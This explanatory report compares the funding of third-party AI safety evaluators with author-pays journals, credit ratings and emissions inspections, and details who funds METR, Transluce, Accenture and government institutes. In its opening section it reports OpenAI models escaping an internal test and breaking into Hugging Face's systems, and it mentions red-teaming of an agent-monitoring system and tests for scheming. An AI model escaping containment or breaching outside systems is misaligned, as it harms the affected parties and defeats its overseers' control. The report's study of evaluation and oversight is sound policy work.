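# Who Pays the Evaluator: Funding Third-Party AI Safety Assessment and the Lessons of Author-Pays Publishing

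## What third-party AI assessment and author-pays publishing are

Third-party AI assessment is the testing or inspection of an AI model, or of the company that builds it, by an organisation that the company neither owns nor runs. In author-pays publishing, the author of an academic paper, or the author's funder or university, pays the journal a fee once it accepts the paper, and anyone can then read the paper for free. In both, an outside judge gives a verdict that other people will rely on, and the party being judged may also pay for the judging. Journals have worked this way on a large scale for about two decades. AI assessment is much newer, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding it yet.

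### What AI evaluators do

The models being assessed are "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. Developers are the companies that build these models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a developer's work, usually by testing its models.

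Much of the testing looks for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The evaluator gives the model tasks, scores the results and checks whether they cross a threshold at which the developer's own safety policy requires extra safeguards. In other tests, the evaluator acts as an attacker and tests the safeguards themselves by trying to get the model to do things it should refuse.

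Some third-party assessment consists of checking the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes several ways to do this. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, which is most useful when a result is close to a threshold. An assessor can also review whether the tests measure the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens may show only that a model knows microbiology. Or the assessor can look for weak steps in the argument from the test results to the decision to release. The Forum also includes work in which outsiders provide a developer with specialist skills or extra staff. This is closer to contract work than to judging, so a fee for it is less troubling.

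OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models. The field has since moved towards inspecting companies as well, because much of the risk depends on how a developer runs its models in-house. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing a model from outside does little to show whether its developer would notice an escape like this. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover information security, internal use of AI and how a company makes safety decisions.

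An organisation can therefore be an "evaluator", an "auditor" or an "embedded evaluator", depending on the work it is doing at the time. METR, a nonprofit that specialises in frontier models, has done all three kinds of work.

METR (2026) acted only as an evaluator when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the finished model and a version with its guardrails off through an API (an interface that lets outside software query a model), and let METR read the model's raw written reasoning. METR tested the model on a suite of software tasks and published a report, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve first.

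An auditor checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and issues a conclusion. METR came close to this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo full audits every year, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

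An embedded evaluator has staff working inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The term is also used for more limited access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026, but cautions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that their access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant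 it.

How much an assessment proves depends on what the assessor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from level one, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide, to level four, where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the best existing practice was at level one and that levels three and four were not yet feasible.

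Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who use the results. An insurer needs risk data to price a policy, and a government agency buying an AI system would rather consult a shared assessment than run its own. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), regulators follow results through public leaderboards, technical reports and audits, and can make evaluation mandatory. Kalkar and colleagues add businesses that adopt AI tools and the public affected by them, and complain that evaluation increasingly focuses on developers' questions instead of those of these groups.

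Hardly any of these people can check the work themselves. Developers keep much of the evidence confidential, sometimes with good reason, since it could help attackers or competitors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this, so readers know where evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

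### How journals work, and who pays for them

Publishing a paper in a journal is a simpler process. The author submits a manuscript to an editor, who reads it and either rejects it straight away or sends it out for peer review. In peer review, specialists in the field, often two or three of them, report on the paper's methods and claims and advise the journal to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Reviewers usually work unpaid and mostly take the author's data on trust, so their reviews fall nearer the bottom of an assurance scale than the top. The editor then decides, often after a round of revision, whether the journal will publish the paper.

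Databases such as Web of Science, MEDLINE and the Directory of Open Access Journals index journals that meet their criteria. A listing makes a journal's papers easier to find and suggests to outsiders that someone has checked the journal. New journals have to publish for at least a year before they can apply, so a new journal may be missing from the indexes whether or not it is honest.

For most of the twentieth century, subscriptions, chiefly from university libraries, paid for most journal publishing, though some scientific societies also charged authors by the page. A subscription publisher sells the journal as a whole, so its income does not depend on whether it accepts any single manuscript. Under the article processing charge (APC) model, readers pay nothing and the journal earns a fee for each paper it accepts. A rejected manuscript takes up staff time but brings in no fee.

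Author fees spread in the 2000s with open access, the movement to make research free to read. The web had made papers cheap to distribute, and campaigners objected to paywalls on publicly funded research, but editing and hosting still had to be paid for. BioMed Central, a commercial publisher, began charging authors in 2002. The nonprofit Public Library of Science did the same when it launched its first journal a year later. Research funders then added pressure, most visibly through Plan S, a 2018 initiative of mainly European funders that obliges the researchers they support to publish open access. Publishers also found that the fees provided a dependable income.

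Open access and author-pays publishing are different, though discussions of bad journals often confuse them. Many open-access journals charge authors nothing, and some subscription journals do charge them. A commenter on *Deceptive Publishing*, a 2015 post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, made this point and added that the open-access movement had made author charges respectable, making it easier for subscription journals to impose them too.

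The post was about journals that take an author's money under false pretences. It gave two reasons why these are nearly always open-access journals: this kind of scam works best when authors pay, and the one person then keeping a blacklist was a declared opponent of open access who left subscription journals off it. Such journals are usually called "predatory", a term that dates from 2010. For years people used the term loosely, and more than 90 checklists for spotting predatory journals came into circulation, often contradicting one another.

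In April 2019, 43 people from ten countries met in Ottawa to agree on a definition. They included publishers, funders, librarians, researchers and patients. The work took a three-round survey and twelve hours of discussion, and Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019), in *Predatory journals*, published the outcome in *Nature* with 32 co-authors. Predatory journals and publishers, on this definition, "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". They also show some mix of the following:

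- false or misleading information, such as an invented impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) or a misrepresented editorial board;
- departures from best editorial and publishing practice, such as having no policy on retractions;
- a lack of transparency, for instance about fees or about how to contact the publisher;
- aggressive and indiscriminate solicitation, typically repeated e-mails flattering researchers who work in some other field.

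An "and/or" joins the items in the original wording, so it is not clear how many of them a journal must show.

The definition does not test the quality of peer review, which the group called its most controversial omission. Grudniewicz and colleagues considered peer review important but thought its quality was impossible to assess at present, because many legitimate journals keep their reviewers' comments private. They also left out the general quality of the journal, since a poor but honest journal can look much like a dishonest one, and the intent to deceive, which is hard to establish from outside. *Deceptive Publishing* had made that intent the dividing line. The definition does not mention author fees either, although the article around it describes journals that collect fees and skip the checks they promised.

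The remaining criteria concern a journal's visible conduct. The clearest case is a journal that takes fees while giving false or misleading information about its peer review or other services. A journal with lazy reviewers and a truthful website would escape the definition. An AI evaluator that tests carelessly but describes itself accurately would also escape it, and such evaluators may well be a more likely problem than dishonest ones.

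### The roles side by side

| Role | Academic publishing | AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Party being judged | Author | Developer |
| Judge | Journal | Evaluator |
| Payment | APC | Assessment fee |
| Favourable verdict | Acceptance | A report that supports the developer's safety claims |
| Those who rely on it | Reader or hiring committee | Public or regulator |

A bad verdict harms those in the bottom row. Grudniewicz and colleagues describe a woman with breast cancer, "Jane", who had run out of standard treatments. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions, and both of them thought it offered real grounds for hope until a relative recognised the journal as predatory. Hiring and tenure committees also rely on journals, because they treat a list of publications as evidence that other experts have approved the candidate's work. *Deceptive Publishing*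 imagines a candidate who is a few papers short and knowingly picks a sham journal, betting that the committee will not look up every title. The candidate and the journal both get what they want, while the committee, which took no part in the transaction, is misled.

The comparison is imperfect, especially because there are few AI developers and they control what evaluators can examine. But third-party AI assessment and author-pays publishing are similar enough that two terms from the study of auditing and regulation apply to both.

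Capture means that a judge serves the interests of those it judges rather than of those who rely on its verdicts, and it can happen without bribery. Kalkar and colleagues worry about evaluators' dependence on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and about the softer influence of the friendships, professional networks and habits of thought that evaluators share with developers' staff.

Opinion shopping means choosing the judge most likely to give a favourable verdict. It can work even when every judge is honest, as long as some are more lenient than others and the party being judged can choose among them. Authors commonly do a mild version of this when they send a rejected paper to another journal. This is often harmless, because the first journal may have been wrong or the paper a poor fit. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for AI audits so that companies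 cannot shop for favourable auditors.

Some journals funded by author fees reject most submissions, while others publish almost anything. The fee alone cannot explain the difference, so this report asks which safeguards kept the selective journals strict and whether they would also work for an evaluator paid by an AI company.

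## How a fee can bend a verdict

A fee puts pressure on a judge when the judge's income depends on the verdict. In author-pays publishing the link is direct, because a journal collects an article processing charge (APC) only for papers it accepts. An AI evaluator usually earns the same fee whatever it reports, but an unfavorable report could lead the developer not to hire it again.

### Fees that depend on acceptance

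Suppose a journal spends *c* on reviewing each submission and *k* on publishing each accepted paper, and accepts a fraction *a* of the manuscripts it receives. It then reviews 1/*a* manuscripts for every paper it publishes. Rejected authors pay nothing, so the fee on the one accepted paper has to cover all of that reviewing:

break-even APC = *c*/*a* + *k*

Suppose each review costs $200 (*c*) and each publication costs $300 (*k*). A journal that accepts 10% of submissions reviews ten manuscripts per published paper and must charge $2,300. A journal that accepts 50% reviews two and needs only $700. The successful authors at the stricter journal pay the extra $1,600 to cover reviews of the additional papers it rejects. A lax journal can therefore undercut a strict one, which will appeal to authors who mainly want another publication on their CV.

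The fee also affects an editor's decision to accept or reject a paper after review. By then the journal has already spent its $200. Accepting the paper brings in the fee and costs only another $300, so the stricter journal, which charges $2,300, gains $2,000 from each extra acceptance, while the one that charges $700 gains $400. If the stricter journal receives 1,000 submissions a year and raises its acceptance rate from 10% to 20% without changing its fee, its income doubles from $230,000 to $460,000, while its costs rise from $230,000 to only $260,000. It goes from breaking even to making $200,000 a year. This lasts as long as authors will keep paying the same fee to publish in a less selective journal.

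McCabe and Snyder (2005), in *Open Access and Academic Journal Quality*, built a formal model with the same two costs, in which a profit-seeking journal "overpublishes" if its acceptance fee exceeds the cost of publishing one more paper. Such a journal accepts everything, including papers its editor knows to be bad. The result is this extreme because they deliberately left out any concern for long-run reputation. They noted that the Public Library of Science charged $1,500 per accepted paper and nothing per submission, and suggested it might be relying on its reputation to keep standards up. Moving part of the charge to submission would weaken the incentive to overpublish. Paying the editor a fixed salary would also weaken it, because an editor who cares even slightly about the journal's standing would then have no reason to accept bad papers for their fees.

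Who pays can change the standards of even a nonprofit journal, according to Jeon and Rochet's *The Pricing of Academic Journals* (2009). They modelled a journal run purely for the benefit of its readers. When readers pay, the journal has to recover its publishing costs from them, so it publishes fewer papers than would be best for society. When authors pay, it no longer takes those costs into account and publishes too many. A for-profit journal can also set its standard too low under author fees, because it ignores the time that readers waste on weak papers. Still, in the nonprofit model, moving to author-funded open access makes society better off as long as it brings in more readers.

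### Fees that do not depend on the verdict

An evaluator on a flat fee gains nothing today from a kind report. It may still have something to lose from a harsh one. In purely financial terms, leniency pays when

future income protected > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $1 million a year and expects to keep it for five years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, a lenient one protects an expected $1.5 million (30% of $5 million). If being found out would cost the evaluator $10 million in lost work, lost grants and legal costs, leniency is more profitable when the chance of discovery is below 15% (1.5/10).

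*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) derives a similar condition for credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a bond is to default. In its model, an agency inflates a rating whenever its fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation. Its reputation suffers only if the bond defaults, because nobody investigates a bond that pays out. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can always tell whether the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme.

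An AI evaluator that played down a model's dangers would be harder to catch. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model later causes visible harm, and a 50% chance that outsiders could then show that the evaluator had known of the dangers. The chance of exposure is only 10%, below the break-even point in the example. Much of the evidence is also confidential, which lowers the chance further.

These figures are invented, and many evaluators would refuse to soften a report at any price. The inequality describes the pressure they work under. It also implies that a useful safeguard should reduce the income at stake, make exposure more likely, or increase what the evaluator would lose if exposed.

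### Where the pressure comes from

The income at stake can be much larger than the assessment fee, and some of what an evaluator stands to lose is not money at all. The main channels are these:

- A fee can depend on the verdict. APCs do, and so did credit rating fees. As Bolton and colleagues describe the business, a bond issuer saw the proposed rating first and typically paid only if the agency went on to issue it.
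- The client may come back. In a sample of subprime mortgage securities that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals, so upsetting one of them was expensive. Their model predicts more inflation for issuers that return often or have large issues to rate.
- The judge may sell the client other services. Rating agencies also offered paid advice before the rating itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, does paid work for industry partners, aims to charge at least what consultants charge, and puts the profits mainly into its public research. It commits to disclosing research sponsorship by industry.
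- The developer controls future access. It can offer an evaluator less time or a more restricted version of the next model, or nothing at all. This affects even an evaluator that takes no money from developers, since it cannot do its work without something to test.
- Staff may want jobs at the developer, or have friends there. The benefit of a kind report then goes to an individual, while the organisation bears most of the damage if the report turns out to be wrong.
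- Donors and evaluators may own shares in AI companies. A donor with a large stake in a developer loses money if a damaging report lowers the company's value, and an evaluator may hesitate to publish one even if the donor never mentions it. Evaluators can have stakes of their own. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

A flat fee paid in advance closes only the first of these channels. Bolton and colleagues examined a plan of this kind that New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies had agreed to. In their model, the plan removes the incentive to inflate a rating, but issuers can still shop around and publish only the ratings they like. The researchers also warn that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into getting the rating right.

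### Bias without bad intent

Much of the risk probably comes from judges who don't make the calculation described so far and would be offended by the suggestion that they do.

Testing an AI model involves many small decisions with no single right answer, such as how long to keep trying to draw out a dangerous capability, whether a near miss counts as a success, and how strongly to word the conclusion. Suppose a test gives an alarming score. A careful evaluator checks for bugs, finds one and reruns the test. If the first score had been reassuring, the same evaluator might not have looked for a bug. Each step is defensible and nobody has lied, but errors that favour the developer go uncorrected more often than errors that hurt it. The threat of exposure does little to prevent this, because the evaluator does not believe they have done anything wrong.

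Credit rating agencies had the same kind of discretion. Bolton and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that agencies frequently adjusted the output of their own risk models before settling on a final rating, usually upward. Analysts may have inflated the ratings deliberately, or they may have sincerely thought the models too pessimistic, and the final ratings would look the same either way.

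The bias does not always favour the party being judged. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a study in which the paying client was an investor. The client's position biased participants' ratings, although less so when the rated company's own investors were more sophisticated. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but if it holds up, changing who pays may change the direction of a bias without removing it. An evaluator funded by donors worried about AI could lean towards alarming conclusions for the same reason that one funded by developers could lean towards reassuring ones.

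Opinion shopping can also make a whole market lenient even if no evaluator changes its standards, because strict evaluators lose business. Kalkar and colleagues see this in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that couldn't get the top rating from one agency went to another that would give it.

### Evidence from credit ratings and car inspections

Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two firms rated the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

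While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market cannot easily explain the rise, because Moody's ratings were the benchmark. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay a higher fee or because it had more to gain from a better rating.

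Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, so this evidence that payment bends verdicts may be weaker than it looks. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they started charging issuers, and it interprets the higher ratings as a sign of better information. An issuer may well tell more to an agency it pays. Payment could both bias ratings and improve the information behind them. The same trade-off applies to AI, since a developer may share most with the evaluators it has the closest relationship with. The ratings study still shows that a change of payer can measurably shift the average verdict, even in a business where the agencies insisted they were independent.

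Car inspections offer a much larger sample and a clearer view of repeat business. In New York State, private garages carry out emissions tests for the state, which fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages have to attract drivers by means other than price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed all 28 million computerised tests that 11,423 licensed facilities carried out from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and tested whether facilities with more rivals passed cars more often.

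Each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more once Bennett and colleagues controlled for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so one extra rival meant that about one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect shrank with each further rival but remained positive up to the sixth.

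Garages with many others nearby might have been more lenient for reasons other than competition, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. To test this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that inspected only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities. These facilities had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages, and a larger effect on cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate.

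The study also shows why a garage can have a large incentive to pass cars even when the test fee is small and fixed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When a driver left, the garage lost the repair work as well as the test fee, and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee came to an estimated $2,200 a year. The chance of punishment was low. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, and revoked or suspended the licences of fewer than one in fifty stations (175). New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient, perhaps because they had few customers and little reputation to protect.

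The two studies agree that neither the rating agencies nor the garages needed a bribe to become more lenient. But neither study is a randomised experiment, and Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates instead of observing it. Economists did run a randomised trial on how pollution auditors are chosen and paid in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### When reputation disciplines a paid judge

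Rating agencies have long answered that selling good ratings to bad companies would destroy the trust that makes their ratings worth buying, since investors rely on a rating only if they trust it. This argument is sound but incomplete. It also explains why an author may pay more to publish in a strict journal, where acceptance is valuable because the journal rejects other papers.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests the argument in a formal model. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only when a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. A good reputation makes an inflated rating valuable, so an agency can build trust by being honest and then profit from that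 trust by inflating ratings. As partial support, the paper shows that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose in the eight years before the study.

The incentive to inflate a verdict also depends on who uses it. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's conflict of interest, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more an agency earns by inflating its ratings. Their model predicts the worst inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer bonds fail. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, likewise argue that the value of a reputation changes with economic conditions, including fee income, the risk of default and competition to hire analysts. Frontier AI has some features of a boom. Investment is heavy, and most models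 have so far been released without a catastrophe, which makes a lenient verdict look correct even when it was careless.

Competition between judges does not necessarily help the way it does in markets for most goods, because the buyer of a verdict may want something that harms everyone else. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, two rating agencies often serve investors and issuers less well than one, because the issuer can buy only the more favorable rating. The New York garages behaved similarly.

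Reputation also does less to keep evaluators rigorous when the law creates the demand for their work. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that reputation can keep ratings sound, and that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. If a rule requires a rating, a company will buy one whether or not anybody believes it. Compulsory AI audits carry a similar risk. Charnock and colleagues note that the Illinois law has each large developer "retain" its own auditor. The law guarantees auditors some work, and a developer that wanted only to comply could look for the least demanding one. But the law also stops developers from escaping scrutiny by hiring nobody, so whether it helps will depend on who may act as an auditor and who checks the auditors' work.

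### Where AI assessment differs from publishing

An AI evaluator has a strong incentive to be lenient because it has only a handful of possible clients. A journal deals with thousands of authors, and a rejected one can do it little financial harm. If the evaluator in the earlier example had many clients paying $50,000 a year instead of one paying $1 million, leniency towards any one of them would protect only $75,000. With the same $10 million at risk, the break-even chance of exposure would fall from 15% to 0.75%, and honesty would nearly always be more profitable.

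A developer's control over access can also bend the verdict. An author has to hand over the manuscript to get it published, though not always the data behind it. A developer can decide how much of the model and the company the evaluator sees. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed that outside auditors of the leading models had mostly been limited to sending queries and reading the answers. They argue that this makes rare failures hard to find, and that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings and the records of its development. Access has improved since then, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that most outside evaluators had still not seen developers' live internal systems. With limited access, even an honest evaluator can reach a favourable verdict because it missed a problem. In *Outsider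 Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that all of them had some way to give auditors access to confidential information, whereas AI had no equivalent.

The shortage of qualified evaluators makes it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable opinion, which gives a respected evaluator some bargaining power. But it also means that few organisations can check a doubtful result, so the chance of exposure falls. Cost also limits checking. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one academic project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tests. Developers can also do without outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in the public documentation of frontier models and found that developers had carried out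 68% of them internally, and that the same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly. If demand brings in many new evaluators, opinion shopping will become easier, and the New York garages suggest that newcomers may be the most accommodating.

Two differences favour AI assessment. The first is that an evaluator can be paid even if its report is damning, whereas a journal collects its APC only if it accepts the paper. Kalkar and colleagues want a rule that no evaluator earns more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since paying more for failures would create a bias of its own.

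Developers may also want to know the truth about their models. A company that releases a dangerous model can face lawsuits, stolen data and angry customers, and one that overlooks a flaw in its own security may be the first victim, so developers have good reason to pay for a tester who finds such problems. Authors also benefit when a reviewer catches a mistake, but many would still prefer to be published, and an error in an obscure paper may never harm them. Developers' interest in the truth encourages honest findings and is probably the best reason to think that developer-funded assessment can work at all.

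The developer's interest in accuracy is strongest, however, for problems it can fix quietly. It is weaker when a finding would delay a release or when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and it may not extend to publication. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired a consultancy to audit its system. Raji and colleagues describe the public reporting of that audit as conflicted and argue that a company can manipulate even a hired expert's work when it controls publication. A developer could pay the same evaluator for an accurate private report and a flattering public one.

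## Who pays AI evaluators now

Developers run most of the published tests of frontier models themselves, and a fairly small group of donors, companies and governments pays for much of the rest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the broadest picture of this funding. It examined 75 system cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. It matched every evaluation cited in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

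Outside evaluators ran only about 166 of the 519 evaluations, or roughly two per system card. These evaluators often shared the same philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and their funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if the money had been allocated at random. Some had taken money from a developer whose models they helped to evaluate.

The method misses any outside test that a developer left out of its system card. A count of evaluations is also a crude measure of effort, because a short quiz counts as much as weeks of expert attacks. The researchers acknowledge that they could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Evaluators may have reasons to keep some of this private. METR (2026) sorts its information, including details of its funding and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets, into six levels of confidentiality,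 from public to internally siloed. METR names many of its donors, but outsiders cannot easily check whether any evaluator's list is complete.

### Money from developers

The largest sum in the field comes from a deal between a developer and a consultancy. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models, try to break their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The $1 billion is a forecast of each company's investment, not a fee.

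Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. In the same announcement, the company said that the money should ideally come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Clients rarely concede that their own way of paying is second best. The concession doesn't make Accenture more independent, but it will make direct payment harder for Anthropic to defend if an alternative appears.

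The two companies also had a large commercial relationship before the evaluation deal. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group to sell and install Anthropic's Claude models at other companies. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the company's largest deployment ever. The partners also agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products.

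Accenture therefore earns money when other companies adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales. That would be true even if someone else paid for the evaluation. Having Faculty do the testing may help, as long as its staff aren't rewarded for selling Claude, but Accenture still owns Faculty.

On the other hand, Accenture is a global firm with many clients, so losing the evaluation contract would not threaten its survival, as losing a main client could for a small evaluator. Accenture also has some bargaining power because Anthropic would not want to lose such a big customer. Its AI income does not depend on Anthropic alone, since it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But this also gives Accenture a commercial interest in the success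 of two of the developers that most need evaluating.

### Donations

METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and has never accepted money from an AI company, although it uses free access to their models. It does not charge for its risk assessments. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and employees of the trading firm Jane Street.

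These sums are large for a nonprofit but small for the AI industry. In November 2025, METR (2025) told potential donors that it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in all. If Anthropic spreads its expected $1 billion evenly over five years, it will spend $200 million a year, about 13 times as much. Donors can keep a small group of specialists independent of developers' money, but they seem unlikely to pay for a team inside every frontier company.

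METR has also tightened its rules on gifts from AI company employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this as one way METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

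Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI companies and publishes the share of its revenue they make up. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. All of it was unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

Employees of two companies that Transluce might evaluate supplied 38% of its income. They donated as individuals, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. But many of these donors probably own shares in their employer, which gives them a financial stake in what Transluce reports.

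The 38% figure may also understate the connection, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money. The figure would leave out someone who left Anthropic in May and donated in June out of shares earned there. Even so, Transluce's disclosure is more useful than a general assurance of independence, because readers can judge the size of the problem.

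An AI investor's money can also reach an evaluator through a fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $548,000 to METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. The grant included $428,000 in matching money, pledged on condition that others gave too. METR confirms on its own page that it has received money on the fund's recommendation. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. He is also well known for worrying that AI could destroy humanity, so it is not obvious which way his money would bias an evaluator, if at all.

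The same few funders also support other organisations. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's main supporters included Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support METR, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. If two or three of these funders changed their priorities in the same year, several organisations could face funding shortfalls at once.

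Donors also influence which questions evaluators study. Open Philanthropy published a call for proposals on measuring AI capabilities because it judged that these evaluations were not on course to support the safety commitments that relied on them. That judgement was reasonable and did not favour a particular result, but evaluators that depend on such grants have a reason to study dangerous capabilities rather than, for example, whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

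Far more of this money may come from Anthropic in future, because all seven of its co-founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* projects a total of up to $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes. The pledge names no recipients. METR's rule would stop it from taking any of this money directly while the founders work at Anthropic, but Transluce could accept and disclose it.

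### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues consider these two bodies and a handful of specialised private organisations the core of the field. Developers use both kinds. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that the American and British institutes had tested its o3 model, as had METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The testers received early versions of the model and the versions OpenAI was considering for launch.

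Governments also support private evaluators. AISI helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

A government institute does not need developers' fees to pay its staff, and it can keep testing a company it has annoyed if it still has access. But access has so far been mostly voluntary for governments too. Their institutes also answer to politicians, who can change an institute's leadership, budget or purpose. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer reported, in an issue titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, that CAISI would have a new director. Governments may also want their own country's AI companies to win, which could make it awkward for their institutes to publish a harsh verdict. A publicly funded evaluator therefore needs some protection from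 the government of the day.

### Fees, products and investors

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, but refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

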